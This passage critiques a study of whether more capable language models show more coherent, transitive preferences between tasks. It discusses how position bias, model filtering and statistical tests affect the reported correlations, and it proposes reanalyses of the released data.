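Stronger models tend to have less of this bias. The figures that Wang and colleagues list for each model give a correlation between the size of the bias and the Intelligence Index of about −0.44 on the Quora questions and −0.48 on the GDPval tasks. Position bias could therefore produce part of the coherence trend by itself.

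Wang and colleagues checked this by leaving out every model with a bias of more than 200 points in either direction. On the Quora questions, 14 models remain. Pearson's r weakens from −0.67 to −0.60 but is still significant (p = 0.02), while Spearman's ρ weakens from −0.65 to −0.43 and is no longer significant (p = 0.13). On the GDPval tasks, 13 models remain, and neither correlation is significant (r = −0.25, p = 0.42; ρ = −0.22, p = 0.48). They accept that weak models with strong biases may have inflated the GDPval trend.

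A narrower range of capability explains little of this, since the spread of Intelligence Index scores hardly changes for the Quora sample and shrinks by about 5% for the GDPval sample. Losing a third of the models does matter. The 95% range for the filtered GDPval correlation is −0.70 to 0.35, which is consistent with either a substantial trend or none. For the Quora questions, the range is −0.86 to −0.10.

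The filter also changes the mix of models. All six models it removes from the Quora sample answered without reasoning, as did six of the seven it removes from the GDPval sample, so the filtered trends are mostly trends among reasoning models. The cut-off is also arbitrary. The filter removes Gemini 2.5 Flash from the Quora sample with a bias of about 200 but keeps Sonnet 4.6 in the GDPval sample with a bias of 196.

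### Are the unfiltered results better?

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative. They think circular choices are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or inconsistent values.

That is a fair argument for anyone who wants to predict how consistently a model will choose in deployment, provided the options also appear in random order there.

It is a weaker argument for the researchers' further claim that more capable models have more transitive preferences. A bias towards the first option reflects how a model reads a list. In the example above, the model ranks x, y and z in the same order throughout, and only the bias changes. The circles also depend on the order in which the researcher showed each pair, so a second run with new random orders would produce different ones.

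The researchers don't apply their argument consistently either. They also measure preference strength, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from one half, but they remove position bias before calculating it. They should treat the bias the same way in both measures, including it only if it is part of a model's preferences.

Preference strength provides some evidence that position bias doesn't fully explain the trend. It rises with all seven measures, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.84 for the Quora questions and 0.53 to 0.64 for the GDPval tasks. But it measures how decisive a model is, not whether its choices fit one ranking. Some of the bias may also remain after the correction. Each question is compared with only nine others, and the fitting procedure pulls scores towards zero when the data provide little information about them. A model that nearly always picks the first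 option reveals very little about its preferences, so its fitted preferences could be too weak.

Adjusting for the size of the bias would waste less data than removing models, because it would keep all 20. The bias has a correlation of −0.44 with the Intelligence Index. If its correlation with cycle probability on the Quora questions were 0.6, the adjustment would weaken the trend from −0.67 to about −0.57. The true figure could be higher or lower, and the study's data are enough to calculate it.

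### Reanalyses that need no new answers

Wang and colleagues released their analysis code, the models' responses and the tables of fitted scores. The simplest use for them is to recalculate all seven correlations on the 15 models that have every score. If the Intelligence Index's correlation on the Quora questions is then near −0.80, the apparent advantage of GPQA Diamond came from comparing the measures on different sets of models.

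Checking whether the ranges of the seven correlations overlap is also not enough to compare them. They all use the same cycle probabilities, and the capability measures are closely related, so much of the error is shared and cancels in the difference. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin published a standard test for comparing such correlations in 1992. With 20 models, a measure that correlates at 0.97 with the Intelligence Index would need a correlation with cycle probability of about −0.75 to differ significantly from the index's −0.67. A measure that correlates at only 0.75 with the index would need about −0.86. By this test, neither the Coding Index, at −0.64, nor the LMArena rating, at −0.70, can be distinguished from the Intelligence Index.

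The released data would also make it possible to replace the rough ranges for release date with one partial correlation, and to fit separate trends for models with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues already split the sample this way when they study the models' dislike of tedious tasks. Each of the two main groups has nine models, so only a very strong trend would show up clearly, but a trend that vanished in both groups would point to reasoning as the main cause.

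For a more searching test, a researcher can simulate a model's choices many times, using the fitted scores, the position bias and the order in which each pair appeared, and count the circles. The simulated model has one ranking by construction, so all its circles come from bias and chance. If the real model produces no more circles than the simulated one, its circles are not evidence of inconsistent values. Any excess would measure preference coherence better than the raw count does, and one could plot it against all seven axes. Repeating the analysis without the leisure questions would show how much of the Quora trend depends on a single favourite category.

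The existing answers cover each pair of tasks in only one order. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same forced choice between tasks but presents every pair in both orders, which balances the order bias within each pair instead of leaving it to chance. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls for all their experiments, so asking about each pair in the other order would cost no more than that.
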